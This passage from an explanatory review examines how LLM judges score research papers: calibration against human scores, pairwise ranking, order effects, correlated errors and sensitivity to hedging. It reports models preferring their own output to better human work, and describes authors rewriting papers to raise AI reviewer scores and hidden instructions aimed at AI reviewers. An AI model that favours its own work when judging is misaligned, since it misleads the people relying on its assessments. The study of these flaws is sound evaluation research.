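| Direct rating | 6 | 0.5% | 40.8% | 0.004 |
| Direct rating | Matched to the rejection rate | 66.9% | 57.7% | 0.112 |
| Elo | 6 | 61.4% | 55.3% | 0.076 |
| Elo | Matched to the rejection rate | 62.7% | 55.6% | 0.079 |
| Rejecting every paper | None | 100% | 59.5% | 0 |

After moving the cutoff, direct rating did slightly better than Elo, by 0.032 in kappa (margin of error 0.006 to 0.058), and used about a quarter as many calls to the model. The problem with direct rating was therefore that its scores were too high or too low overall, rather than in the wrong order.

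Neither method was as accurate as rejecting every paper. A judge that rejects 59.5% of papers needs a kappa of about 0.16 to beat that rule, and direct rating reached 0.112. One human reviewer, compared with the mean of the others, reached 0.341. When Huang and Zhou used the conference's actual decisions instead of the reviewers' scores, direct rating beat the rule by 0.3 percentage points. On the smaller set of 232 papers, Elo beat the rule, with 64.2% accuracy against 60.3%, because that set has more papers far from the line between acceptance and rejection.

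These results come from a small 2024 model that read very little of each paper. A current model with the complete text might do better, so the low accuracy does not show a general limit on LLM judges. But setting a separate cutoff for each method before comparing verdicts is a useful check for any model.

To move the line, a conference only needs to know roughly what share of papers it will accept, and it often knows this because places are limited. A funder that wants to know whether any proposal is good enough has no such number. Ties can also prevent the line from matching the intended share exactly. Averages of three whole-number scores come only in thirds, so the closest available line for direct rating rejected 62.4% of papers instead of 59.5%.

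### Turning comparisons into scores

Elo, which comes from chess, turns many pairwise verdicts into ratings. It starts all papers at the same rating. Before each comparison, it calculates paper A's expected result from the current ratings R:

expected result of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

new R(A) = R(A) + 32 × (actual result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. When two papers have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A paper rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.76, so it gains only 8 points by winning but drops 24 by losing.

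The Bradley–Terry model, which Ding and colleagues used for neutron-beam proposals, estimates the strengths that best fit all the comparison results at once. Unlike Elo ratings, these estimates don't depend on the order of the comparisons.

Neither method shows how good the papers are in absolute terms, so a thousand excellent papers could get the same set of ratings as a thousand poor ones. In Elo, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating never changes. In Bradley–Terry, multiplying every strength by the same number doesn't change the predicted win rates.

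Huang and Zhou converted their Elo ratings to the 1–10 scale by giving the lowest-rated paper a 1 and the highest a 10:

score = 1 + 9 × (rating − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

This conversion tends to put typical papers near the middle of the scale, and the human average of 5.2 was also near the middle. Part of Elo's advantage with the line at 6 therefore came from the conversion rather than the comparisons. Their results for three models on the 232 papers show that a good average can mean little. The Swiss tournament in the table is the pairwise method Si and colleagues used.

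| Model | Method | Rank correlation with human scores | Mean offset | Kappa, accept line at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Direct rating | 0.42 | +2.13 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Elo | 0.41 | +0.67 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Swiss tournament | 0.08 | +0.04 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Direct rating | 0.00 | +3.42 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Elo | 0.04 | +0.19 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Direct rating | 0.19 | +0.99 | 0.08 |
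| gpt-oss-120b | Elo | 0.04 | +1.11 | 0.01 |

With Llama, Elo removed nearly all of the offset, but the order of the papers was still close to random. The Swiss tournament had the smallest offset, but its rank correlation was not clearly different from zero.

### Anchor texts and scoring in groups

To give ratings an absolute meaning, researchers need anchors, which are texts with known human scores. If a paper's rating falls between those of two anchors that experts scored 5 and 6, experts would probably score it between 5 and 6. The anchors have to cover the scale, and the same judge has to compare them with the new papers.

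Huang and Zhou instead showed anchors in the prompt. For each paper, they gave GPT-4o-mini the three most similar papers from a set of 100 ICLR 2024 submissions, each with its average score. With these anchors, the mean offset rose from 2.13 to 2.51, and the rank correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.37.

They mainly blame the choice of anchors, which were papers whose reviewers all gave the same score. Few of these were very good or very bad. The mean score of the three anchors shown with each paper had a standard deviation of only 0.93, compared with 2.16 for the scores of the papers to be scored. But a narrow range doesn't explain why the offset grew. The anchors averaged about 5, so a model that used them properly should have lowered its scores. The model's scores were also almost unrelated to those of the anchors it saw (correlation −0.12), which suggests it largely ignored them.

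In another test, GPT-4o-mini scored five papers in one prompt. This raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.74 to 1.13, but the mean offset was still 1.98. The scores also depended on the other papers in the group. The paper that all three human reviewers gave a 1 got a 7 when the other four papers were about as weak, and a 4 or 5 in three randomly mixed groups. A group score is therefore partly a ranking within the group, so random grouping is essential. Papers listed earlier in the prompt also tended to get higher scores.

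### Order effects and inconsistent preferences

Position matters in pairwise comparisons too. In their study of information systems articles, Li and colleagues had Gemini Pro compare each pair of articles of the same type twice, swapping the order the second time. They used the distance between the resulting ranking and a perfectly consistent one to estimate how often a single verdict was wrong. The estimated error rate was between 22% and 41%, depending on the type of article, while random guessing would give 50%. If errors are independent, a rate of 40% means swapping the order changes the winner for 48% of pairs.

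There was no expert ranking, so these rates measure inconsistency, not disagreement with people. The task was also hard, because all the articles came from top journals and Gemini read only their introductions and conclusions. The models, Gemini Pro 1.0 and 1.5, are now old.

Asking the judge to compare each pair in both orders, and counting disagreeing verdicts as a tie, cancels a consistent preference for the first or second position. This doubles the number of judgments, and if the preference is strong, most pairs end in ties.

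A judge can also prefer paper A to B, B to C, and C to A. Huang and Zhou cite research that found such cycles in LLM judgments. No set of scores can match all three preferences. If these were the only comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model would give the three papers equal scores.

More comparisons help only up to a point. When Huang and Zhou ranked all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions, the rank correlation between Elo ratings and human scores was 0.132 after 15 comparisons per paper and 0.142 after 25. The two Elo rankings correlated at only 0.81 with each other, even though the second included every comparison from the first. A paper's rating thus depended noticeably on which papers it was compared with.

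Some uses need only a rough ranking of papers. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding the papers near the acceptance line before anyone has read them, so that a conference can give them an extra human reviewer. GPT-5-mini compared 1,000 ICLR 2025 submissions in random pairs, reading up to ten pages of each. The 20,000 comparisons cost about $120.

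The resulting Bradley–Terry ranking separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.65 after 5 rounds, 0.69 after 10, 0.70 after 20 and 0.71 after 40. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as well with ordinary ratings, though on different papers, so these results give no sign that pairwise comparison produces a better order. The ranking was only modestly useful for finding borderline papers. Of the 30% it placed nearest the line, 41% were actually among the nearest 30%, compared with 30% for a random choice.

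### Scoring the same paper several times

Averaging several runs reduces the random variation in a judge's scores. GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings had a reliability of 0.417 from one run to the next. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five runs would have a reliability of 0.78.

Huang and Zhou tested the effect on 230 of the 232 papers:

| Runs averaged | Rank correlation with human scores | Kappa, accept line at 6 |
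|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.396 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.460 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.446 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.482 | 0.046 |

The ranking improved, but unevenly, as expected with so few papers. The verdicts hardly changed, because averaging five inflated scores still gives an inflated score.

Five runs of direct rating also take as many calls as Elo did on these papers, since each paper was in ten Elo comparisons and each comparison covers two papers. Direct rating had the higher rank correlation, 0.482 against 0.410. This difference could be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference between single-run direct rating and Elo was about 0.14 either way.

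Repetition can't remove errors that the judge makes every time. On all 11,513 submissions, the average of three runs had a rank correlation of 0.204 with human scores. Given the reliability of 0.417, even unlimited runs would raise that to only about 0.25, well below the 0.445 for a single human reviewer. Averaging direct ratings with Elo raised the correlation from 0.204 to 0.211, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer models Guo tested vary less between runs, so repetition would help them less.

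### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Sometimes the question is about a whole set of texts, such as how good an AI system's reports are on average. Suppose an LLM judge gives 1,000 reports an average score of 7.1. The researchers pick 50 of them at random and have experts score those. The experts' scores are 1.4 points lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. Then:

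corrected average = 7.1 − 1.4 = 5.7

margin of error = 1.96 × 1.2 / √50 = 0.33

The experts would therefore have given the 1,000 reports an average of about 5.7, plus or minus 0.3. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. In general,

corrected average = judge's average over all texts − average of (judge's score − human score) over the human-scored texts

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no verdicts, this estimate is unbiased at any sample size. Its error has two parts, one that shrinks as the judge scores more texts and one that shrinks as people score more. In the example, nearly all of the error comes from the human sample, so having the judge score 10,000 reports would barely narrow the margin of error, but increasing the number of expert scores from 50 to 200 would halve it.

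The judge's scores are 1.4 points too high on average, but the error differs from report to report, so the correction applies only to the average. If the errors follow a bell curve, a report that the judge gives a 7.1 could get anything from a little over 3 to about 8 from an expert. A larger human sample would make the 1.4 estimate more precise, but it would not narrow that range.

The method also raises the question of whether the judge is worth using at all, since 50 random expert scores already give an unbiased average. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, answers it with the effective sample size, the number of human scores that would give the same precision without a judge:

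effective sample size = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

where n is the number of texts with human scores, N is the total number of texts and r is the judge's correlation with the human scores. With n = 50, N = 1,000 and a correlation of 0.5, the 50 expert scores are worth about 66. With a correlation of 0.42, the best that Qin and colleagues got from DeepSeek-V3.2 (a rank correlation, though usually close enough), they are worth 60. With 0.2, roughly GPT-4o-mini's correlation across ICLR 2025, they are worth 52.

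Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and advises against using a judge with an r² below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45). Many of the judges tested on papers and proposals fall below the lower limit. Correcting their averages would still work, but almost all the information would come from the experts.

### Comparing two groups

Comparing two systems, or papers from two fields, requires a separate sample of human scores for each, because the judge may be more generous to one of them. Arawjo illustrates this with simulated scores for two versions of an AI interview coach. The judge favoured long feedback, but the better version wrote shorter feedback. On 60 sessions scored out of 25, the judge put the better version 0.08 points behind, which looked like a tie. After a correction based on 15 human scores per version, the better version was ahead by 1.43 points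 (margin of error 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true difference of 1.5.

The correction is worth making even when a judge agrees closely with the human scores, as the one in this example did, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because when a judge has little random error, even a small bias towards one group becomes statistically significant.

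Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-scored texts per group, with 15 as the minimum. Researchers have to choose these texts at random, because the gap they measure on only borderline texts, or only the texts the judge scored highest, may not hold for the rest. They also need to develop the judge's prompt on different texts, because a correction based on the texts used for tuning, such as Fan and colleagues' reports, would underestimate the judge's errors.

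### Mapping single scores to the human scale

The same 50 reports can also provide a formula for converting each of the judge's scores. Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the experts' scores have one of 1.4, and the two correlate at 0.5. There are two common ways to draw a straight line between them. For a report that the judge gives an 8, they produce:

matching the spread: 5.7 + (1.4 / 0.8) × (8 − 7.1) = 7.3

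regression: 5.7 + 0.5 × (1.4 / 0.8) × (8 − 7.1) = 6.5

Qin and colleagues matched the spread of the judge's scores to that of human scores to compare research fields. The converted scores have the same average as human scores and the same number of very high and very low values. But only regression gives calibrated scores. If the relationship between the judge's and experts' scores is linear, experts give an average of 6.5 to reports that the judge scores 8, while matching the spread converts that 8 to 7.3.

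Calibrated scores can still be imprecise. After regression, the typical error for one report is 1.2 points, only slightly less than the 1.4 from giving every report the average score of 5.7. The regression line is also uncertain with only 50 reports, so the 6.5 has a margin of error of about half a point. This margin is wider for scores further from the average.

Neither line changes the order of the reports or separates ties. Li and colleagues make this point with a formula that stretches a judge's narrow range to the full scale. If a judge uses only 6, 7 and 8, these become 1, 5.5 and 10, but all the papers that got a 7 still tie. Jiang and Ng's fitted score can change the order because it combines seven separate ratings.

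### When a correction no longer applies

A correction is valid for one model with one prompt on one kind of text. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, the correction that suits DeepSeek's plain prompt would make scores from the selective prompt 1.26 points too low. The offsets in Huang and Zhou's comparison of three models show that changing the model can matter just as much.

A correction can also fail when the mix of texts changes. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, a correction based on ordinary submissions would leave GPT-4o's scores for accepted papers 0.91 points too low. A correction for a whole conference doesn't remove the offsets between fields.

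*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a correction for yes-or-no verdicts that can survive a change of texts. It uses two rates from a human-checked sample, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects:

corrected share = (share the judge accepts + rejection rate for wrong answers − 1) / J

J = acceptance rate for correct answers + rejection rate for wrong answers − 1

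This works as long as both rates stay the same for the new texts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example where they didn't, using exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of an LLM judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared sample put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a margin of error too small to close the gap.

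The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (J = 0.09) than for Qwen (J = 0.38). Because the formula divides by J, a low J magnifies any mismatch. Prediction-powered inference with a separate sample for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, 14.9 points, was too large. These were short exam answers, but a judge of research reports could also be better at spotting one system's mistakes than another's.

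When only the judge or its prompt changes, researchers can update the correction by running the judge again on texts that experts have already scored. They need new expert scores when they move to a new field or want to evaluate reports from a new system.

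## What moves scores apart from scientific quality

Fitting a judge's scores to human scores does not change which features of a paper the scores depend on. Suppose good researchers tend to write confidently. A judge that rewards confident writing will then rank papers much as experts do, even if its scores depend little on the experiments. That agreement will weaken when confident writing becomes a poorer sign of quality, for example because researchers use an LLM to polish weak papers. Correlations with human scores cannot reveal the problem, but researchers can look for it by rewording a paper without changing the science and having the judge score both versions.

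### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

In October 2026 Macharla Vasu and colleagues reported such a test on the 504 ICLR 2026 papers they also used to compare LLM and human scores. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways. Two versions differed in how certain the authors sounded, with more boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", in the confident version and more hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", in the cautious one. The other two differed in their range of vocabulary, stock phrases and sentence structures, based on linguistic research on how native and non-native speakers write academic English. All four versions had to be grammatical.

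The rewriting model had to keep every claim, number, citation and technical term, and roughly the same length. It rewrote each section without access to the rest of the paper, so it could not bring in material from other sections. Between 57% and 80% of the sentences stayed the same, depending on the version. Six LLMs then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as acceptance.

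| Judge | Mean score, confident | Mean score, cautious | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

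All six judges scored the confident versions higher, by 0.14 (GPT-5.5) to 0.78 points (GLM). Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because a judge's scores vary from run to run, but random changes should be equally common in both directions. The difference between the last two columns is therefore the effect on the acceptance rate. It is 18 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GLM and about 5 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Gemma and Qwen accepted almost everything in either version.

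Claude also agreed with the human scores and decisions better than GPT-5.5 and Gemini did. So a judge can agree relatively well with reviewers and still change many verdicts when only the wording changes.

The native and non-native versions got nearly identical scores, and no judge had a statistically significant preference. To check that the judges could detect the difference, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told them to give weight to linguistic style. On 126 papers, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini then favoured the native version 6.8, 4.3 and 2.2 times as often as the non-native one, respectively. Without that instruction, four of the six judges rated the native versions slightly higher for clarity, which the writing should affect, but this didn't change their overall scores. Confident wording raised all six judges' ratings for soundness, significance and evidence.

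The experiment mostly measures how much heavy hedging lowers scores. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six judges scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions above the originals. Claude and Gemini scored the confident versions below the originals. One possible reason is that the confident and cautious versions both omitted every mention of an appendix, as the rewriting instructions required, which may have made the papers look less thorough. This omission would not affect the comparison between those two versions.

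Adding boosters does not reliably raise scores either. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a program to insert hedges into the confident versions, scores from GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini all fell. Scores also fell when the program inserted boosters into the cautious versions. The program followed simple rules, and a text full of both "may" and "clearly" probably reads badly.

Hedges may be more than style. "The method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", and a reviewer could reasonably take the hedge as a sign of weak evidence. The rewriting model had instructions to keep the strength of each claim, but an automatic check of factual consistency gave the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1, against 0.965 for the confident ones. When the check ignored hedges and boosters, the cautious versions' score rose to 0.935. Some of the drop in the judges' scores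 may therefore be reasonable. Still, the experiments and results were the same in both versions, so a judge that relied mainly on those should not have changed its verdict on nearly a quarter of the papers, as Claude did. Roughly 16% of Claude's verdicts also differed between the native and non-native versions, in almost equal numbers each way, so much of that instability is probably noise.

### Rewriting a paper to suit the judge

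Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM a paper's source file and an AI review of the paper, asked for a rewrite in a single prompt, and sent the result back to the AI reviewers without a person checking it. On 60 ICLR 2026 papers, this raised the AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average without any new experiments. The rewrites also made the papers more similar to one another.

Some of that increase may be deserved, since clearer writing makes a paper better. The test doesn't show which changes raised the score, because the rewriting LLM had read the judge's objections and could change many things at once. Still, raising the score took little effort. Conferences reject papers that contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers, but many allow authors to use LLMs to improve their writing, so this kind of rewriting can be within the rules.

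### Long titles and dense formulas

Researchers can also look for features of real papers that go with a gap between the judge's score and the human score. Qin and colleagues did this for four LLMs on their set of ICLR 2024 submissions. For each feature, they compared the third of papers that had the most of it with the third that had the least. They adjusted for research area, author characteristics and the human score that SciBERT predicted from the text. They also gave more weight to papers that could have been in either group, judging by these characteristics.

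Two features of papers were associated in the same direction with the gap between LLM and human scores for all four LLMs. Relative to human scores, the LLMs scored papers with long titles 0.74 to 0.91 points higher than papers with short titles, and papers with many formulas for their length 0.10 to 0.29 points lower than papers with few.

The figure for title length is suspiciously large. Changing the tone of an entire paper had a smaller effect on five of the six judges in the previous experiment. Papers with long titles probably differ in other ways too, and statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. Even allowing for the noise in human scores, SciBERT's prediction captures only a little over half of what reviewers agree on, so a good deal of the difference in quality remains unadjusted for. If papers with long titles are weaker in ways that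 SciBERT misses, any judge with compressed scores will seem to overrate them.

The gap could also come from the human reviewers, who may be harsher on papers with long titles or more impressed by formulas than they should be. For formulas, the gap may instead arise because the PDF-to-text converter garbled some of them, making the papers harder for the LLMs to follow.

A controlled change avoids most of these problems. If a researcher shortens a paper's title and has the judge score the paper again, the authors, topic, experiments and human score all stay the same. With enough papers and repeated runs, a consistent difference in the judge's scores must come from the title. Qin and colleagues call their results associations and recommend controlled changes as the next step.

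### AI-written text

Many papers now contain text written by an LLM, and an LLM judge might prefer it. Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in real reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. They counted a paper or review as LLM-assisted if a detector based on word frequencies attributed more than 15% of its text to an LLM. LLM-assisted reviews scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference between these gaps (margin of error 0.22 to 0.53) looks like favouritism towards LLM-assisted papers.

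Paper quality explains most of the apparent preference of LLM-assisted reviews for LLM-assisted papers. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the papers that a set-aside human review rated 3 or lower and 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher. LLM-assisted reviews also give weak papers higher scores in general than other reviews do. Suppose they add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to the others. If 60% of LLM-assisted papers and 30% of other papers are weak, LLM-assisted papers gain 0.30 points on average and other papers gain 0.15, even though no reviewer prefers LLM-assisted writing.

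When Sharma and colleagues compared LLM-assisted and other reviews of the same paper, the extra generosity fell from 0.38 to 0.10 points, and the remaining 0.10 could be chance. Among accepted papers it was 0.13, also within the margin of error. The evidence for papers of middling quality is mixed. A regression still showed an extra half point for them, while the same-paper comparison showed 0.08 for papers rated 5 and −0.09 for papers rated 6. That comparison had only about 65 LLM-assisted papers at each rating, so a small preference remains possible.

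These reviewers may have chosen the scores themselves and used the LLM only for the wording. But the scores GPT-4o gave on its own followed the same pattern.

A judge might still prefer text from its own model family. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores each LLM judge gave systems built on its own family with the scores other judges gave those systems. Their main judge, Qwen3.6-27B, is also the model their own system runs on, so it could have favored that system. Its preference for its own family was negligible, and lower than Claude 4.8's. But comparing LLM judges with each other cannot detect a preference they all share, such as one for AI-written proposals over human ones.

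Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, did run a test that compared AI work with human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks as ones that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Yet the models preferred their own output to better human work.

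This is a more serious failure than a half-point bonus for style, because the judge picks the worse work. Familiar wording could be the cause, or a model that misses the key finding when it writes a report may miss it again when it judges one. These tasks are not conference papers, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for papers. The result is most relevant to AI research systems that score their own ideas and drafts.

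### Why several models are not several independent reviewers

A conference might average the scores of several models to dilute any one model's preferences. This works better when the models make different mistakes.

AI reviewers seem to repeat each other's criticisms more often than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues compared human reviewers' criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with those of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. If we pick one criticism at random from each of two AI reviews of the same paper, the two make the same point about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviews.

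The difference in review length exaggerates this contrast. The AI reviewers could list at most five points and averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. Short lists of major problems overlap more easily. Multiplying each rate by the length of the other review gives about 0.9 matches for each AI criticism and 0.3 for each human one. By that rough measure, AI reviewers repeat each other three times as much as people do, rather than seven times as much.

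Adding more AI reviewers also helped less than it would have if they found points independently. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points in a human review, and all three together raised 46%. Two reviewers who each found a random 27% would together find 47%, about as many as the three models did. Some overlap is normal, though, because some problems are easier to find than others.

AI reviews also repeat the same phrases. Baumann and colleagues found "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews each appeared for fewer than 1% of papers.

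The effect on scores follows from a standard formula. Call the part of a judge's score that is unrelated to the paper's consensus value its error. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ, the mean of m judges has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

The second term shrinks as the number of judges grows, but the first stays the same.

The correlation of 0.49 between GPT-5.1's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores in the study by Baumann and colleagues is not itself ρ, because two good judges should agree. The human consensus accounts for about 0.22 of it. Under the earlier model of reviewer scores, about 52% of the variation in GPT's scores and 90% of the variation in Claude's is unrelated to that consensus, so the errors correlate at roughly

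(0.49 − 0.22) / √(0.52 × 0.90) = 0.39

This estimate is rough because it is based on only 60 papers, and anything the models detect that human reviewers miss counts as error. The table uses ρ = 0.4 and σ² = 1.

| Judges averaged | Error variance if independent | Error variance if ρ = 0.4 | Number of independent judges with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
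| 10 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 | 2.5 |

Ten such models are worth about two independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two and a half.

Errors that LLM judges share also weaken studies that check one judge against others. Liu and colleagues chose Qwen3.6-27B as their main judge partly because its ranking of systems agreed well with the consensus of the other four judges. That agreement would be just as high if all five made the same mistake. A panel of both people and LLMs is less likely to share a mistake. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a criticism from an AI matched one from a person about 5% of the time, close to the 3% for criticisms from two people.

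### Human reviewers respond to style and reputation too

An LLM judge's biases would matter less if the reviewers it replaced shared them. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, whom Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite, found preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. At the medical journal *Stroke*, submissions from non-English-speaking countries had lower acceptance rates even after adjustment for other factors, though this, like the link with title length, is an association in real papers. Qin and colleagues cite an experiment by Tomkins and colleagues in which information about the authors also affected reviewers' recommendations.

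None of the six LLM judges had a significant preference for native-sounding English in their overall scores, so they may be fairer than people in this respect. But earlier work that Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite found that LLM reviewers respond to authors' affiliation, seniority and publication history, so hiding these details is useful with both human and LLM reviewers.

We don't know whether hedging sways LLMs more than people, because only LLMs reviewed the confident and cautious versions. Kousha and Thelwall, also cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, found that text length and linguistic complexity were more closely associated with ChatGPT's research scores than with experts' scores in many fields. This suggests that LLMs are more sensitive to style, but an association doesn't show that style changed the scores. Having people review a sample of the rewritten papers would directly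 test whether hedging affects LLMs more.

Even if people and LLMs were equally sensitive on average to features other than scientific quality, a single LLM judge's preferences would be easier to exploit, because authors with access to the model can score their drafts with it and revise them to raise the score before submitting.

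## Tests against something other than reviewers' scores

Most studies of LLM judges treat human scores or verdicts as the right answer. But reviewers are sometimes wrong, and a judge that assesses those papers correctly gets a lower agreement score.

Suppose the reviewers reach the right verdict on 80 of 100 papers, and a judge agrees with them on 80 of the 100. The judge could be right on all 100, if its 20 disagreements are exactly the reviewers' 20 mistakes. With the same agreement rate, it could also be right on only 60, if it repeats all 20 mistakes and adds 20 of its own. Averaging more reviewers' scores doesn't remove a mistake they share.

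To find out which kind of judge they have, researchers need a standard other than reviewers' scores. They have tried experts' ratings of individual criticisms, errors planted in papers, later citations, and the results of carrying out research ideas.

### Experts rate single criticisms

In their May 2026 study, Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists, who rated reviews of papers in their own subfields, first judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged how significant it was, and if it had any significance, they judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient. The combined measure is the share of criticisms that were correct, fully significant and well supported. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

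| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Sufficient evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but its correct ones were more often significant. Its lead on the combined measure was between 3 and 20 points, allowing for the margin of error. Claude and Gemini were statistically tied with the best human.

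Part of the AI reviewers' lead may come from the format. Their five-point limit favoured major problems, while the human reviews also included small corrections. The best human reviewers made about twice as many good criticisms in total, with 544 rated fully positive compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. But raising the limit to fifteen points did not lower the share of good criticisms from the newer GPT-5.4 (93.8% with five points and 95.5% with fifteen), although an LLM rather than scientists did the rating in that test.

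The ratings are also opinions, and two scientists who rated the same criticisms agreed on the level of significance only 60% of the time. But a narrow question about one criticism is easier to check than an overall score, and the scientists could give credit for points that the paper's reviewers missed. About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 48% of those were rated fully positive. A test of agreement with the reviewers would have counted these valid points against the AI.

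### Good criticisms with uninformative scores

The scientists' written comments describe 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common was not knowing a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The detail was missing, but the scientist who rated the criticism explained that CERN keeps such material internal and doesn't expect authors to share it. Other common weaknesses were excessive demands and claims that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude said a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

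The physics example shows how a judge can write good criticisms and still give uninformative scores. Nearly every paper has several real weaknesses for a judge to find, so an informative score has to reflect how much they matter compared with the ones in other papers. Suppose a judge starts at 10 and takes off a point for each valid criticism. A strong paper with four small gaps gets a 6, and so does a weak paper with three small gaps and an experiment that doesn't test its main claim. All eight criticisms are correct, but a reader can't tell from the scores which paper is better.

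Kim and colleagues' study rated reviewers' criticisms rather than their scores, and journals had published all 82 papers, so it couldn't test whether the AI reviewers would separate publishable work from the rest. Its results therefore don't conflict with the compressed scores in other studies.

### Errors known to be in the paper

Researchers can test LLM judges without relying on anyone's opinion of a paper by planting errors in it and checking whether the judges find them. In Alharbi's August 2026 audit, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large found only 12.1% of 145 planted errors with an ordinary prompt. The errors included contradictory numbers, reversed conclusions and misdescribed figures. Alharbi left the contradicting evidence in place and checked that a reviewer could detect each error. A review counted as finding an error only if it identified both where the error was and what was wrong.

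Detection rates varied greatly by type of error. From the text alone, Pixtral found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the contradictory numbers, while Qwen found 28% and 1%. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

Alharbi checked the reviews of the flawed papers against the list of planted errors but did not compare their scores with those of the clean versions, so the audit doesn't show whether the flawed papers scored lower. Any drop would probably have been small because the models detected so few errors. The 55 papers had an average of 2.6 planted errors each, so if a model noticed only 12% of them and took off a full point for each one it noticed, the average score would fall by about 0.3 points.

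In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested the scores that LLM reviewers give. They had an LLM damage the logic of 133 accepted papers to make 391 flawed versions, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim or adding a result that the experiments never produced. Because any edit can change a review a little, they also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout.

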